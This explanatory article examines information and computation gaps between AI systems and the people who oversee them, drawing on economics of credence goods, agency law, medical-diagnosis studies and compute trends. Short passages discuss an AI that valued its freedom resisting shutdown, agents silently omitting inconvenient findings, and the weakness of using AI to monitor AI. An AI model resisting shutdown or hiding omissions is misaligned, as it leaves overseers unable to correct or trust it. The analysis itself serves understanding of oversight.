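# Asymmetric knowledge and computation between AI systems and people, and why the gap is expected to widen

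## What does it mean for an AI to know or compute more than the person it serves?

An AI system often has information, knowledge from training or computing power that the person it serves does not have. A coding assistant may have read every file of a program whose owner has opened only a few, and a chess engine examines millions of positions while a human player considers a few dozen. The gap between the AI and the person is the difference in what each knows, can observe or can compute.

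Economists have studied knowledge gaps between people since the 1960s as information asymmetry, mostly in markets where a seller knows more than a buyer. The gap between AI systems and people matters in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing harm, because developers rely largely on human judgement to train, correct and stop these systems. People judge badly what they cannot see, do not know or have no time to work out.

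### Language models in brief

Most of these systems are language models. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token. A token is a piece of text; a short common word is usually one token, and a long or rare word is several. Developers train the model on books, web pages and program code. They compare its predictions with the token that actually comes next, then adjust the parameters to make that token slightly more likely. After many of these adjustments, the parameters hold a good deal of chemistry, case law and programming, although nobody entered it as a list of facts. To write, the model picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so it uses more computation on an answer when it writes out long reasoning first.

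After this stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one way to train it to do so. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second model. RLHF therefore rewards answers that evaluators prefer, which are good only as far as the evaluators can tell.

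### Observation, knowledge and computation

An AI can "know more" than a person in three senses. The simplest is that it has observed something the person has not. For example, a system that manages a mailbox has read Tuesday's message from the supplier, and its user has not. The second is that it learned facts or skills in training that the person lacks. If a patient and a language model read the same blood-test report, the model may connect the low sodium value with the patient's blood-pressure pills, because its training text included pharmacology.

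One party can compute more than another even when both have the same data and know the same rules. In chess, both players see every piece and know how it moves, so neither starts with private information, meaning something that one party has observed or knows and the other does not. The position and the rules determine whether White can force a win, but finding the answer takes computation. With about thirty legal moves at each turn, four moves by each side produce 30⁸, or about 656 billion, possible continuations. An engine discards most of them and searches far deeper than a person can in the time allowed, so it can find a winning move that the person misses.

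A person who cannot find an answer may or may not be able to check one they are given. Anyone who can divide can find the two prime factors of 8,051 by trying 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on up to the twenty-third prime, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. For a three-hundred-digit number with two large prime factors, the same procedure would take longer than the age of the universe, yet a person who is given the factors can confirm them on a laptop with a single multiplication. The claim that a chess move wins by force usually cannot be checked so quickly, because one has to follow the opponent's replies.

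Distinguishing these gaps is useful because each closes in a different way. Forwarding the supplier's message closes a gap in observation immediately. Explanation can close a gap in knowledge, but slowly, and the person has to take some of it on trust in the meantime. A pure gap in computation narrows with more time, a faster machine, or an answer in a form that is quicker to check than to find. More data doesn't help, because the person already has all of it.

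Knowing more and computing more overlap somewhat. Training is itself an enormous computation, so a chess network that picks a good move without any search is drawing on work that computers did months earlier. Speed also lets a system observe more, since one that reads ten thousand documents in an hour will see things its user never will.

The size of the gap also depends on which people the AI is compared with, what tools they have, and how much time they have. On a difficult tax question, an AI may know far more than a single user but only about as much as an accounting firm that employs a tax lawyer. If the single user has a calculator, any gap in arithmetic disappears. If the user has a second AI, the gap is harder to measure. Together they can compute about as much as the first AI, but the user still has to decide whether to believe the second one, so part of the gap is now between the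 user and their own assistant.

### What "more informative" means

For observation, statistics has an exact definition, which goes back to work by David Blackwell in the early 1950s. Call the unknown fact the state, and let each party receive a signal whose probabilities depend on the state. The first party's signal is more informative than the second's if the second is a noisy version of the first. More precisely, there must be a random procedure g that takes in the first signal x, never looks at the state s, and puts out signals y with exactly the second party's probabilities:

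P₂(y | s) = Σₓ g(y | x) P₁(x | s), for every state s.

Suppose a pump is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and an AI reads a sensor that is right 90% of the time. The operator hears the reading over a bad line that reverses it one time in four, so what the operator hears is right with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. If a correct decision to run or stop the pump scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the AI's expected score is 0.9 and the operator's is 0.7. Statisticians call the operator's signal a garbling of the AI's, because it is the AI's signal with noise added. Blackwell proved that a garbled signal is never more useful than the original, whatever the decision, the stakes or the parties' prior beliefs. He also proved the converse, that if one signal is at least as useful as another in every possible decision, the second is a garbling of the first.

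Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked by how informative they are. If an AI has read a contract and its user has had lunch with the other party, neither signal is a noisy version of the other, and each is more useful for some decisions. An AI and its user are probably in this situation most of the time, and when they are, the AI does not have "more information" by Blackwell's definition.

When two parties act together, the definition of a garbling has to cover a pair of observations. Garber, Subramani and colleagues needed such a definition for *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, which models whether an AI that knows things its user does not should let the user switch it off. A procedure that takes in both parties' observations could give the person a copy of the AI's. That would formally be a garbling, but the person would know more than before. Garber and colleagues therefore allow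 only procedures that scramble each party's observation separately, though the scrambling may use a shared random draw.

Blackwell's standard ignores the effort of computation. Suppose one party receives the number 8,051 and another receives the same number with its factors, 83 and 97. The shorter signal is a garbling of the longer one, because deleting the factors produces it. The longer signal is also a garbling of the shorter one, because factoring the number and appending the result requires no information beyond the number itself. The two are therefore equally informative by Blackwell's standard, and would be even if the number had three hundred digits. The standard describes an ideal Bayesian reasoner, who revises probabilities by Bayes' rule and draws every logical consequence of an observation at once, and so could learn nothing from a chess engine.

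Models of this kind therefore cannot represent a gap that is purely in computation. One workaround is to treat the result of a calculation as another sensor reading, and Garber and colleagues list faster computation, along with extra sensors, among the reasons an AI might observe more than a person. This is a reasonable simplification, but it ignores the fact that a person may be able to check a calculation they did not do, whereas they cannot reconstruct a sensor reading they did not see.

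### Principals, agents and the human precedents

Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. (In AI, "agent" also means a system that plans and acts through tools such as a web browser. Such a system is an agent in both senses when someone gives it a task.) The agent may want something different from the principal and usually knows more, often because the principal sought that expertise.

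The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, divides the resulting problem into difficulties before and after hiring. An employer cannot easily tell a competent candidate from an incompetent one, and may struggle later to establish whether the employee did the work well. Both difficulties recur with AI, since a firm may not be able to find out in advance whether a general-purpose assistant can handle a specialised task, or afterwards whether it did so properly.

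Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how a market can collapse when buyers know less than sellers before the deal. Suppose the quality x of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. Every car ought to change hands, but buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all of them must sell at one price p. Only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, so the average car is worth 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer, which is less than the price. Changing p does not help, so no car sells, even though each could have been sold at a price that left both sides better off.

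Trade collapses in this model because buyers know that they are ignorant. Suppose instead that naive buyers expect a car of average quality, 1, and will pay up to 1.5 for it. At a price of 1.5, owners sell every car of quality up to 1.5, so the cars sold have an average quality of 0.75 and are worth an average of 1.125 to the buyers. Many cars sell, but buyers lose an average of 0.375 on each.

People who know that an AI system has seen more than they have can ask questions, discount its answer or decline to act on it, but people who don't suspect the gap do none of this. A fluent answer doesn't show them what it leaves out. Kolt raises the related worry that users may be unaware of conflicts of interest between themselves and the companies that build their agents. Formal work is less useful here. Garber and colleagues, for instance, make the standard assumption that both sides know the structure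 of the game they are playing, so their results don't cover a gap that one side doesn't suspect.

The economist Kenneth Arrow observed in 1963 that physicians know far more than their patients about what a treatment will do, and that both sides know this, which affects their whole relationship. He noted that customers nearly always lack knowledge of how a product is made, which does little harm in most markets, whereas the problem in medicine is that patients don't know the consequences of what they buy. Applied to AI, this distinction suggests that a user who doesn't know how a language model works is in the same position as most drivers with their cars, while one who can't tell what will follow from its advice is closer to a patient. Arrow argued that patients could ignore the gap in knowledge if they paid only for results. Because they generally can't, they rely on a general belief in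 the physician's ability and give up much of their freedom of choice.

A patient who recovers may still not know whether the operation was necessary. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for services like this, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) adopts a definition in which the expert knows better than the customer what the customer needs. A car owner, for example, may not know whether a repair required a new engine or a small adjustment. Experts can exploit this by doing too much, doing too little, or charging for work they never did. The paper cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Physicians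 may differ from other patients in their health or their taste for surgery, so the figure does not measure unnecessary operations exactly, but it is consistent with experts overtreating customers who know less.

Much of what people ask of AI is work whose flaws are hard for them to detect. A user can tell that something is wrong when a program crashes, but a summary of forty papers that omits the two inconvenient ones reads as well as a complete summary, so the reader may never notice the omission.

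### Remedies, and how well they carry over

Societies have long had such gaps and have built institutions to manage them. Akerlof lists guarantees, which move the risk from the buyer to the seller; brand names, which let disappointed customers retaliate; and licences for doctors, lawyers and barbers. Patients can pay for a second opinion. Many countries separate doctors from pharmacies so that whoever prescribes a drug does not profit from selling it. A cautious motorist can ask the mechanic to leave the old part in the boot as evidence that it was replaced.

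These remedies are not equally good. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested several features of such markets in a laboratory with 936 participants. Sellers learned whether a customer needed a cheap or an expensive service, then chose what to supply and what to charge. The experimenters varied four conditions in all sixteen combinations:

- liability: the seller had to supply a service good enough to solve the customer's problem;
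- verifiability: the seller had to charge for the service actually supplied;
- reputation: customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before;
- competition: customers could choose among several sellers.

In theory, either liability or verifiability should have been enough to make the market efficient. Liability proved crucial. Verifiability, which let customers see what the seller had done but not whether it was the right thing, had at best a minor effect, and reputation had little. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability sellers still frequently supplied too little.

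The sellers in that experiment always knew the correct treatment, at no cost, so they could only go wrong on purpose. In this respect, the human precedents fit AI badly. Kolt points out that the classical remedies address an agent's motives, while an AI agent often fails because it lacks competence, for example when a customer-service system encounters a situation unlike those in its training data. That judgement fits the agents of early 2025 better than those of late 2026, because incompetence explains fewer of an agent's failures as the agent becomes more capable.

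Where motive does matter, the usual deterrents have little effect on an AI. Fines, the loss of a licence and a ruined reputation deter people because they care about money, work and standing, and Kolt sees no reason to expect an AI to care about these by default. Developers could perhaps train an AI to value its own funds or freedom. But valuing its own funds would create the conflict of interest that the law of agency exists to prevent, and valuing its freedom would give it a reason to resist being switched off.

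AI systems are hard to monitor because of their speed and scale, and because of an older problem, that a principal who lacks the skill to do a job usually lacks the skill to inspect it. Kolt considers using AI systems to watch other AI systems promising but risky, because the monitors are open to the same failures. Getting a second opinion from another AI system has a similar weakness. Two doctors have had different teachers and patients, whereas two copies of one model have had the same training and will tend to make the same mistakes. A model from another company is a better check, though how much better depends on how far the two companies' data and methods overlap.

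Liability and reputation carry over to AI better when they fall on the company that develops it. A developer can lose money and customers, and can respond by changing how it trains its models. But this affects the AI only indirectly, and only for harms that somebody notices and can trace. In some respects, AI is easier to supervise than an employee. Kolt notes that developers can have it log its actions automatically, read the intermediate reasoning it writes out, and run experiments on it that nobody could run on an employee.

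The law of agency also deals with private information more directly, through a duty to disclose it. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard summary of American common law, agents must make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that they know, or should know, if they have reason to think the principal would want them. Kolt thinks it is reasonable to ask the same of AI agents but unclear how to apply the rule, because it is still an open scientific question how to find out what an AI system "knows" and whether it reports this accurately. The rule would be hardest to apply to inaccessible information, which the system knows and uses but which people can neither check directly nor reliably train it to reveal.

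## Where do AI systems already know or compute more than people, and where do people know more?

An AI system has taken in so much more text than its user that, even if it tried to tell the user everything relevant, the user would soon run out of time. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained the larger of two new language models on 33 trillion tokens. A token of English averages roughly three-quarters of a word, so that is about 25 trillion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for an hour a day reads about 5.5 million words a year, or 330 million in 60 years, so the training text amounts to about 75,000 lifetimes of reading.

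That figure is rough, partly because developers split text into tokens in different ways. The technical report for another recent model, *Motif 3* (2026), gives a training volume of 12.5 trillion tokens by its own method and estimates that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion under any of the other methods it compared. Even 12.5 trillion tokens is more than 30,000 lifetimes of reading.

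A model keeps only part of what it trains on. DeepSeek's larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters, about one for every 20 tokens of training text, which is too few to store the text word for word. The smaller model has 284 billion parameters and trained on almost as much text, 32 trillion tokens, but *DeepSeek-V4* reports that it did worse on tests of knowledge. It came close to the larger model on reasoning tests when it could use more computation on each question. Extra computation apparently improves a model's reasoning more than it makes up for facts the model never stored.

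Both models can also take in up to a million tokens of new material at once. That is about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read. If a user gives the AI several years of company correspondence, the AI may therefore read all of it before the user finishes the first folder.

### The speed of speech

Conversation moves information slowly in both directions. *Different Languages, Similar Encoding Efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) compared 17 languages and found that speakers of each convey about 39 bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, the languages carry between 5 and 8 bits per syllable, which is like picking each syllable from 32 equally likely options at the low end and 256 at the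 high end. Speakers of the less dense languages make up for it by talking faster. Conveying 39 bits takes nearly eight syllables at 5 bits each, but only about five at 8 bits each.

At 39 bits a second, an hour of speech carries about 140,000 bits, or less than 18 kilobytes. An ordinary 100-megabit internet connection is about 2.5 million times as fast. This comparison overstates the difference, because files contain a lot of material that the recipient could have predicted. The 39 bits also measure only how hard the syllables are to predict, not how much a listener learns. Still, the person is clearly the bottleneck. An hour of talking to an AI at 150 words a minute produces 9,000 words, which would fill just over 1% of the million tokens that DeepSeek's models accept at once.

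### Computation and the Navier–Stokes proof

A mathematical result from September 2026 illustrates how much more AI systems can compute than people. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars to anyone who settles whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, because a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents working in parallel found the proof about 88 hours after the first one started, and another model then took 17 hours to convert it into a form a computer could check.

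Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours make 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of uninterrupted work by one agent. This is an upper limit, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems after nearly 100 agents had spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about fluids without viscosity. Agent-hours also don't convert neatly into hours of a mathematician's work. An agent writes faster than a person, but thousands of agents on one problem probably explore many of the same dead ends. Their output is easier to compare. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, which one person would need about 300 lifetimes to read at the rate above.

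Computing power on this scale is expensive. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* cites Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who estimated the cost at several million dollars. Someone with an ordinary subscription therefore faces a much smaller gap in computation than a mathematician trying to follow what a leading laboratory's agents did.

The agents started with little private information. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, but mathematicians could read the same papers. Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already published much of the strategy. They built a flow from infinitely many layers, each well behaved by itself, whose combination broke down. Their construction did not meet the terms of the prize because it needed an outside force that was not smooth. The remaining step was to find a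 similar construction with a smooth force. OpenAI's staff also helped by choosing the problems, assigning different versions to different groups of agents, and passing useful findings between groups. The result is good evidence of a gap in computation, but weaker evidence that the agents had ideas people could not have had. Credit is also in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, appears to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have benefited from the pair's unpublished work. OpenAI says its researchers and agents never saw that work.

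### Diagnosis with equal access to the evidence

An AI may outperform an expert because it has seen more information about the case. A Microsoft study of medical diagnosis, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), largely rules this out. It used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each participant, human or AI, started with two or three sentences about the patient and could then question the patient, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model held the full case file and released a finding only when a participant asked for it. If a participant ordered a test that the published case did not mention, this model made up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would have hinted that the participant was on the wrong track.

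Microsoft published the final results in *Science* in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's system reached the right diagnosis in 83% of these cases. Physicians did so in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

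The physicians and the AI often had different evidence, but only because they asked for different things, and knowing what to ask for is part of a diagnostician's skill. Reference works raised the physicians' score by 14 percentage points, which suggests that facts anyone could look up explain roughly a quarter or less of the 61-point gap between physicians without references and the AI. The rest presumably comes from thinking of the right disease to look up, choosing informative tests and weighing the results, though a physician with a week for each case might have gained more from the same books.

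Simulated cases leave out much of a doctor's work. The model holding the case file replied in clear clinical language, while a real patient may be confused, embarrassed or mistaken about which pills they take. A physician in the room can also notice a patient's colour, smell or way of walking without having to ask. Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, although a hospital would normally bring in specialists for cases this hard. The study also did not measure whether any patient would have fared better. Some of the published cases may have been in the AI's training data, which is partly why Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 most recent ones.

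An AI model also did better than doctors in a test on real emergency-department cases earlier in 2026. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, calls AI "possibly ready for prime time". But he points out that finding a tricky final diagnosis is not typical of clinical medicine, where outcomes are subtler and more varied. These studies support the claim that AI diagnoses difficult cases from given evidence better than a physician working alone, but they are much weaker evidence about who would look after a patient better over a month.

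### Signals that people miss

AI systems can sometimes detect information in an image that people cannot see. *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging* (Gichoya et al., 2022) describes image-recognition models trained to predict the race that patients had reported to their hospitals. On chest X-rays, the models scored between 0.91 and 0.99. The score is the probability that a model gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen patient from the group in question than to one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Radiologists cannot identify a patient's race from these images. The researchers tested some obvious explanations, but predictions from body-mass index alone scored only 0.55, and those from the pattern of diseases 0.61. The models still performed well on images filtered so heavily that people could no longer tell they were X-rays.

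Later work explains part of this. *Acquisition Parameters Influence AI Recognition of Race in Chest X-rays* (Lotter, 2024) found that the models' predictions depended partly on how staff had taken and processed the images. Some of what the models picked up may therefore reflect differences in equipment and practice rather than in patients' bodies. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization* (Yang et al., 2024) found that models trained to detect disease also use demographic information as a shortcut, which can make them less accurate for some groups of patients.

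By Blackwell's definition, the radiologist and the model have equally informative signals because both receive the whole image. In practice, the radiologist can't use some of the information in the image and, before this research, had no reason to suspect it was there. A hospital that removed race from patients' records would reasonably have assumed that a model reading their X-rays had no information about race.

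Language models can also infer personal details that people did not mean to reveal in their writing. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) tested models on the comments of 520 Reddit users, asking for details such as age, income and place of residence. In one example, a user complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, which suggests that the user lives there. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. The answers counted as correct were judgements by people who could use a search engine. The study therefore shows that models can make these inferences much faster than people and, by its estimate, at about a hundredth of the cost, but not that they can infer things people cannot. A person could always have studied one stranger's comments this way, but few would have spent the hours needed to do it for thousands.

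### What people know and AI systems don't

People know things about their own lives and surroundings that no AI has received. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an argument against central economic planning, the economist Friedrich Hayek contrasted scientific knowledge with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty holds of cargo steamers. The shipper needs no general theory, but must know which ship is leaving half empty this week. Hayek argued that a planning office could not collect such knowledge as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in ways that matter for the decision.

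Some of Hayek's obstacles are smaller for an AI system than for a planning office in 1945. An AI that can read every booking, message and sensor log in a shipping firm doesn't need anyone to summarise them first. But it can only use facts that somebody has recorded and given it access to. A shipper who hears from the harbour master over lunch that a crane is about to fail knows something the AI doesn't. Public facts also take time to reach a model. Data collection for *Motif 3* ended in March 2026 and the report came out in August, so by then the model would have known nothing of the previous four months unless someone gave it a search tool or told it.

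The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but cannot put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle or recognise a face. Models can still learn some of it from examples, as they do when they learn to recognise faces from labelled photographs. People keep their advantage when few examples have been recorded, as with an experienced nurse's feel for a particular ward.

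People can know things about their own preferences that an AI system does not, because preferences are facts about the person rather than the outside world. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models a case in which each side has private information. A warehouse robot is about to pull an item quickly from a high shelf. It can sense the condition of the shelf bracket, which the operator on the floor cannot see. The operator knows how much she values speed compared with safety, which the robot does not know.

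Tong values the manoeuvre at +430 on average if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is failing. Suppose, in a variation on this example, that even with its sensors the robot can only estimate a 30% chance that the bracket is failing. The expected value is then 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so the robot should go ahead. If another operator cares less about speed and values a successful retrieval at only 100, the expected value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 840 = −182, and the robot should leave the item where it is. The robot has all the available information about the shelf in both cases, but it can't choose correctly without knowing how much its operator values a successful retrieval.

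People don't always know their own preferences in advance, and an AI can infer some of them from what they write and choose, much as the models in Staab's study inferred where people lived. But the operator is still the authority on whether a guess about her is right. She can tell the AI, but speech carries only about 39 bits per second, which is enough to say "slow down" but not to describe what she would want in every situation that might come up.

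### Why a system can beat experts at one task and fail at a similar one

An AI that is very good at one task may be poor at a related one that people usually learn alongside it. Physicians who solve very hard cases can usually be relied on to order sensible tests, because they learn both skills in the same training. In the 2025 version of the Microsoft study, OpenAI's o3 model on its own diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly, while physicians working without references managed 20%. But it spent an average of $7,850 per case, mostly on tests, compared with the physicians' $2,963. Its instructions were to gather enough information to reach a diagnosis, and they did not mention saving money, which a physician would have known to do. Nori and colleagues then had the same model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom objected to expensive tests that were unlikely to help. Accuracy rose slightly,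 to 79.9%, and the average cost fell to $2,397. The overspending in this case came largely from the lack of an instruction that people take for granted.

AI systems have other weaknesses because some skills are hard for developers to reward. A computer can check whether a formal proof is correct, so a developer can have a model attempt millions of proofs and reinforce the ones that pass. No program can judge nearly as reliably whether a mathematician will find a proof readable. This may be why Buckmaster, in a statement quoted by Quanta Magazine, called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", even though the pair's work with AI produced a computer-verified result that specialists had sought for years. Finding a proof and explaining it are closely related skills in a mathematician, but a model can get better at finding proofs without improving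 as much at explaining them.

A model may also do well for reasons that don't carry over to a new setting. If it has learned to associate a disease with the way one hospital's machines produce an image, it can score highly on that hospital's X-rays and badly on another's, even though a radiologist would see no important difference. Yang and colleagues found a version of this problem when they tried to make models equally accurate for different groups of patients. Their corrections worked on data like the training data but often failed at other hospitals. A hospital therefore has to test a model on its own X-rays to know how well the model reads them.

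## Why is the gap expected to widen, and what could slow or reverse it?

Researchers who expect the gap to widen usually start from how much faster AI systems change than people do. A hospital that tests a model on its own X-rays this year will probably replace it within a few years with one with more knowledge, while its radiologists will change much less. These researchers point to growing computing power, the ease of copying what a model has learned, the spread of sensors, and AI systems that help build their successors. Some also expect people to lose skills as they hand work over to AI.

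An AI can have far more data than its user without the extra data much changing what the user should do. Suppose a farmer can harvest today and lose 30 because the crop isn't quite ripe, or wait and lose 100 if it rains. Harvesting is better whenever the chance of rain is above 30%. If the farmer puts the chance at 60% and an AI with a thousand times as much weather data puts it at 64%, the farmer should harvest either way. If the farmer's estimate were 28% and the AI's 32%, using the AI's estimate would change the decision but save only 0.32 × 100 − 30 = 2 on average, even if that estimate were exactly right. If the farmer's estimate were 10% and the AI's 90%, it would save 60. The arguments for a widening gap are mostly about data and computation, and how much their growth would improve decisions is a separate question.

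### Computing power

The argument from computing power is that models become more capable when developers train them with more computation, and that the supply of computation grows quickly while human brains stay as they are. *Trends in AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI (updated November 2026), puts the growth in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, at 5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, it grows 125 times in three years. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that Epoch uses as its unit. Epoch expects a site that Meta is building to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

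Capability has grown much more evenly. Epoch combines results from many tests into an index, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Each 14-point gain has therefore come with a fivefold increase in compute. If the pattern holds, gaining another 42 points would take 125 times as much compute.

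Compute also accounts for only part of those points. In a separate analysis of how long training runs last, Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Models without the new reasoning methods gained only 6 points a year, so the change of method apparently added more than another year of larger training runs would have. Such an index also has no natural unit, so a 14-point gain may matter little for an AI that drafts letters and a great deal for one that has been narrowly failing at a long programming task.

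Training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year, or about 16 times in three years, while training compute grows 125 times in the same period. Leading developers have outpaced the supply partly by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch's illustration, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share grows by a third each year and reaches 84% in the fifth year. In the sixth, they would need more chips than exist. To keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from about a trillion dollars. Epoch thinks this is feasible only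 if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

The length of training runs is also limited. Runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year, but a very long run isn't worthwhile, because a rival who starts later with better chips and algorithms can finish first. Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about nine months, which the trend would reach around 2027, give or take two years. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5, or 46 times over three years, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

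Such a slowdown would make the gap widen more slowly, but it wouldn't close it. Cheaper chips help ordinary users, but not enough to keep up. The performance that a dollar buys has risen by 49% a year, so a fixed budget buys 3.3 times as much computing power after three years, while the largest training runs grow 125 times. Better algorithms help both sides, but the ratio of a leading laboratory's raw computation to everyone else's still grows nearly fortyfold over that period.

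### Copies that share what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, thinks that digital systems also have a better way to share knowledge. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he notes that computers can run exactly the same model on thousands of machines. Each copy works through different data and calculates how to adjust its weights, which are nearly all of its parameters, to predict that data better. The copies then average their adjustments and all apply the result. Suppose a weight is 0.50 and should rise by 0.04 according to one copy and by 0.02 according to another. Both raise it by 0.03. The copies remain identical, and each has learned from data that only the other saw.

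People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so an adjustment that helped one brain would be meaningless in another. A pupil has to imitate what a teacher says and does, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". The larger DeepSeek model has 1.6 trillion parameters. At one byte each, a fast data-centre link of 100 gigabits a second could copy them in about two minutes. Reciting them at the 39 bits a second of human speech would take about 10,000 years.

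This method of sharing works only during training, and only between copies of one model. Most models in daily use have fixed weights. If one copy learns how a company files its invoices, the other copies don't learn it unless the developer later trains on that conversation, which the customer's contract may forbid. Until then, copies can only leave each other written notes, as people do, though they write and read them much faster. Rival companies' models can't average their weights at all. Averaging also preserves any error the copies have in common, although it cancels errors that differ from copy to copy.

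Hinton compares the model with one person, which overstates the model's advantage, because people make up for the slowness of teaching by specialising. Nobody in a hospital needs to know both cardiology and pharmacology if the cardiologist can telephone the pharmacist. A model that has learned both subjects still has an advantage when neither specialist realises they need to call the other. Hinton's argument is therefore strong for an individual user but much weaker for a well-run organisation.

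### More sensors than anyone can watch

Garber and colleagues remark that an AI may have more sensors than a person, and this applies even to ordinary businesses. A delivery firm with 1,000 vans, each running six cameras for ten hours a day, would record 60,000 hours of video daily and need 7,500 people working eight-hour shifts to watch it. A person who wore recording glasses during every waking hour for a year would need all their waking hours the next year to watch the footage. An AI can process such recordings, given enough computing power, and software agents do something similar with text. One forecasting system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, writes its own searches, and filters the results by relevance and date.

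Wearable cameras and microphones also reduce the advantage people have over AI in private knowledge. If a shipper is wearing recording glasses when someone mentions a failing crane over lunch, the firm's AI gets the information too. Some private knowledge will remain, since a microphone can't pick up an ache the wearer hasn't mentioned or a plan they haven't settled on. That knowledge will probably be a smaller part of what matters to a decision, at least for people who agree to record their lives.

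Most of this footage is useless, but sixty thousand hours of vans in traffic may contain ten minutes that would change what the firm does, and an AI that finds those ten minutes can show them to the manager. In colonoscopy, where a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, AI systems do this in real time, without an extra sensor, by marking suspected polyps on the video the doctor is watching. A review of 20 randomised trials found that such systems raised the share of examinations that detected a precancerous growth by 8.1 percentage points (cited in Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). More sensing can therefore make people better informed if the system picks out the right things and passes them on, although the manager of the vans still can't tell what the AI left out.

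### AI systems that help to build AI systems

AI research consists largely of programming, running experiments and interpreting the results. If AI systems can do part of that work, and better systems do it better, then progress in AI speeds up further progress. Epoch estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, or 27 over three years. If AI systems doubled that pace, three years would bring six years' worth of progress, and the reduction would be a factor of 729.

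Doubling the pace of research is hard because some steps don't get faster. Suppose half the time in a research project is spent writing code and the other half waiting for experiments to finish. An AI that writes the code ten times as fast would cut the total time to 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the original, making the project about 1.8 times as fast. Even if writing the code took no time, the project would be only twice as fast. The limited supply of chips also constrains experiments, although AI researchers might partly get around this by designing smaller or better-chosen ones.

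The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt there will be a sudden take-off. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they accept that AI development already relies heavily on AI, but expect automation to increase gradually. They also question whether more research means more progress. People working on AI have tended to crowd around popular ideas, and they neglected neural networks for decades. Johan Chu and James Evans analyzed more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have a harder time gaining attention in fields that publish more papers. Thousands of AI researchers running on one model might focus even more narrowly on the same ideas, but they would also make it easier to try unpopular ones.

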